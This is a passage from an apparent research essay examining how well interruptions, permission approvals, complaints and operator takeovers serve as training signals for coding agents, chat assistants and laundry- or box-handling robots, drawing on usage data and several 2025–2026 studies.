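| To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
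| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 14 per cent of interruptions came from people who were ready to take over the work and showed no sign of objecting to what the agent had done. RLIF penalises takeovers, so it would penalise the agent for helping enough that the person was ready to take over.

Errors still affect how often people interrupt an agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with interruptions rising as users gain experience, because one comparison follows a changing agent and the other compares people with different habits. So a designer can't tell from the interruption rate alone whether an agent is getting worse or its users are watching it differently.

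Approvals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A click on "approve" may be no better evidence than the "mm hm" that Sara gave when Claire got the day of her class wrong. Many users now start with automatic approval switched on, so leaving it on no longer shows that they have come to trust the agent.

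### Complaints that never reach the log

A conversation log contains a complaint only if the user stayed to type one. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users show no sign of a problem when a conversation fails. They had language models tag 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for 63 signs, such as a frustrated user or an assistant that contradicts itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a summary of the tags whether each conversation had failed, and counted 62,557 failures. In 79 per cent of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12 per cent the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed.

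The 79 per cent includes conversations in which the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. These made up 63 per cent of all the conversations. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any overt reaction was 50 per cent, which is a better estimate of how often people who keep talking let a failure pass.

The failure labels are also less reliable than the agreement between models suggests. Two models' agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, when both read the same summary, but only 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves. The first score may be higher partly because the summary had already settled the difficult cases.

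When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw these new answers, so the test can't show whether people today object to failures more often.

The most common pattern among the silent failures was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends without explanation. People can leave this way because they have given up or because they have found what they need. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* describes a logging error that made satisfied customers look as if they had abandoned the chat. When they left the chat to export a design, the software recorded the export under a new session. Linking each export to the search that produced the material fixed the error.

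Other people leave no record. In *SWE-chat*, the logging tool saves a session only when the developer commits code, so a session may never appear if the developer throws away everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues rated the average session 73 out of 100 for success. If missing, abandoned sessions made up 10 per cent of the total and scored zero, the average would be 66, and at 30 per cent it would be 51. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix small coding faults themselves without mentioning them, but have to say something when an agent ignores an instruction. Ignored instructions may therefore look more common, relative to faulty code, than they are.

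When a system learns from complaints, the corrections it misses are not a random sample. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and are used to arguing about it. Someone who asks about a medieval battle and gets a confident, wrong answer may have no reason to object. Training data built from users' objections would therefore contain many corrections of broken code and very few of errors like this one.

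### Takeovers by robot operators

Robots in commercial use now learn from human takeovers too. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes for a factory. The robot learned from its own attempts, including some in which an expert operator watched and took over remotely when the robot went wrong.

People first labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers trained a value function to predict how many steps the robot still needed, with a large penalty for failing. They then gave each action a label:

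positive if A(o, a) > ε, otherwise negative

Here A(o, a) is the action's advantage over what the value function predicted, o is the robot's observation, and ε is a threshold for the task. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 200 more steps, and after 50 steps it predicts another 180. The robot has lost 30 steps, so with a threshold of zero the label is negative. The robot trains on both positive and negative actions along with their labels, and during deployment the software always sets the label to positive.

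The method exempts the operator's actions from this test and always gives them a positive label. If an operator took the same 50 steps and also lost 30, the robot would learn to copy them. This is the local reading, as in human-gated DAgger. The method doesn't account for why the operator stepped in or whether the robot was about to recover. The robot learns what people want in general from the success labels and the time penalty, not from the takeovers.

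Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act well and that taking over can disrupt the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues' supervisors usually made slower progress than a good robot would have. The researchers accept these drawbacks because takeovers help with large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and the robot can learn to be fast from its own attempts.

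Each of the two rounds of training on boxes used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with takeovers. Afterwards, the robot folded and labelled about 90 per cent of boxes within the ten-minute limit. This doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed. The robot's T-shirt folding also became 50 per cent faster over two rounds, without any takeovers.

Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes software for robots, describes two customers that use its models in daily work. Weave folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra packs online orders in warehouses. At both companies, remote staff step in when the robot struggles, and Ultra says these interventions produce data for the next model. Adding Weave's data to the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry. However, that number depends on the staff's standards as well as the robot's skill, and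 the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the intervention data from that of any other data Weave supplied.

Specialists correct these robots when a shirt isn't presentable by the company's standards. The customers whose clothes are being folded never see the robots at work, so a customer who likes their shirts folded differently will probably refold them at home.
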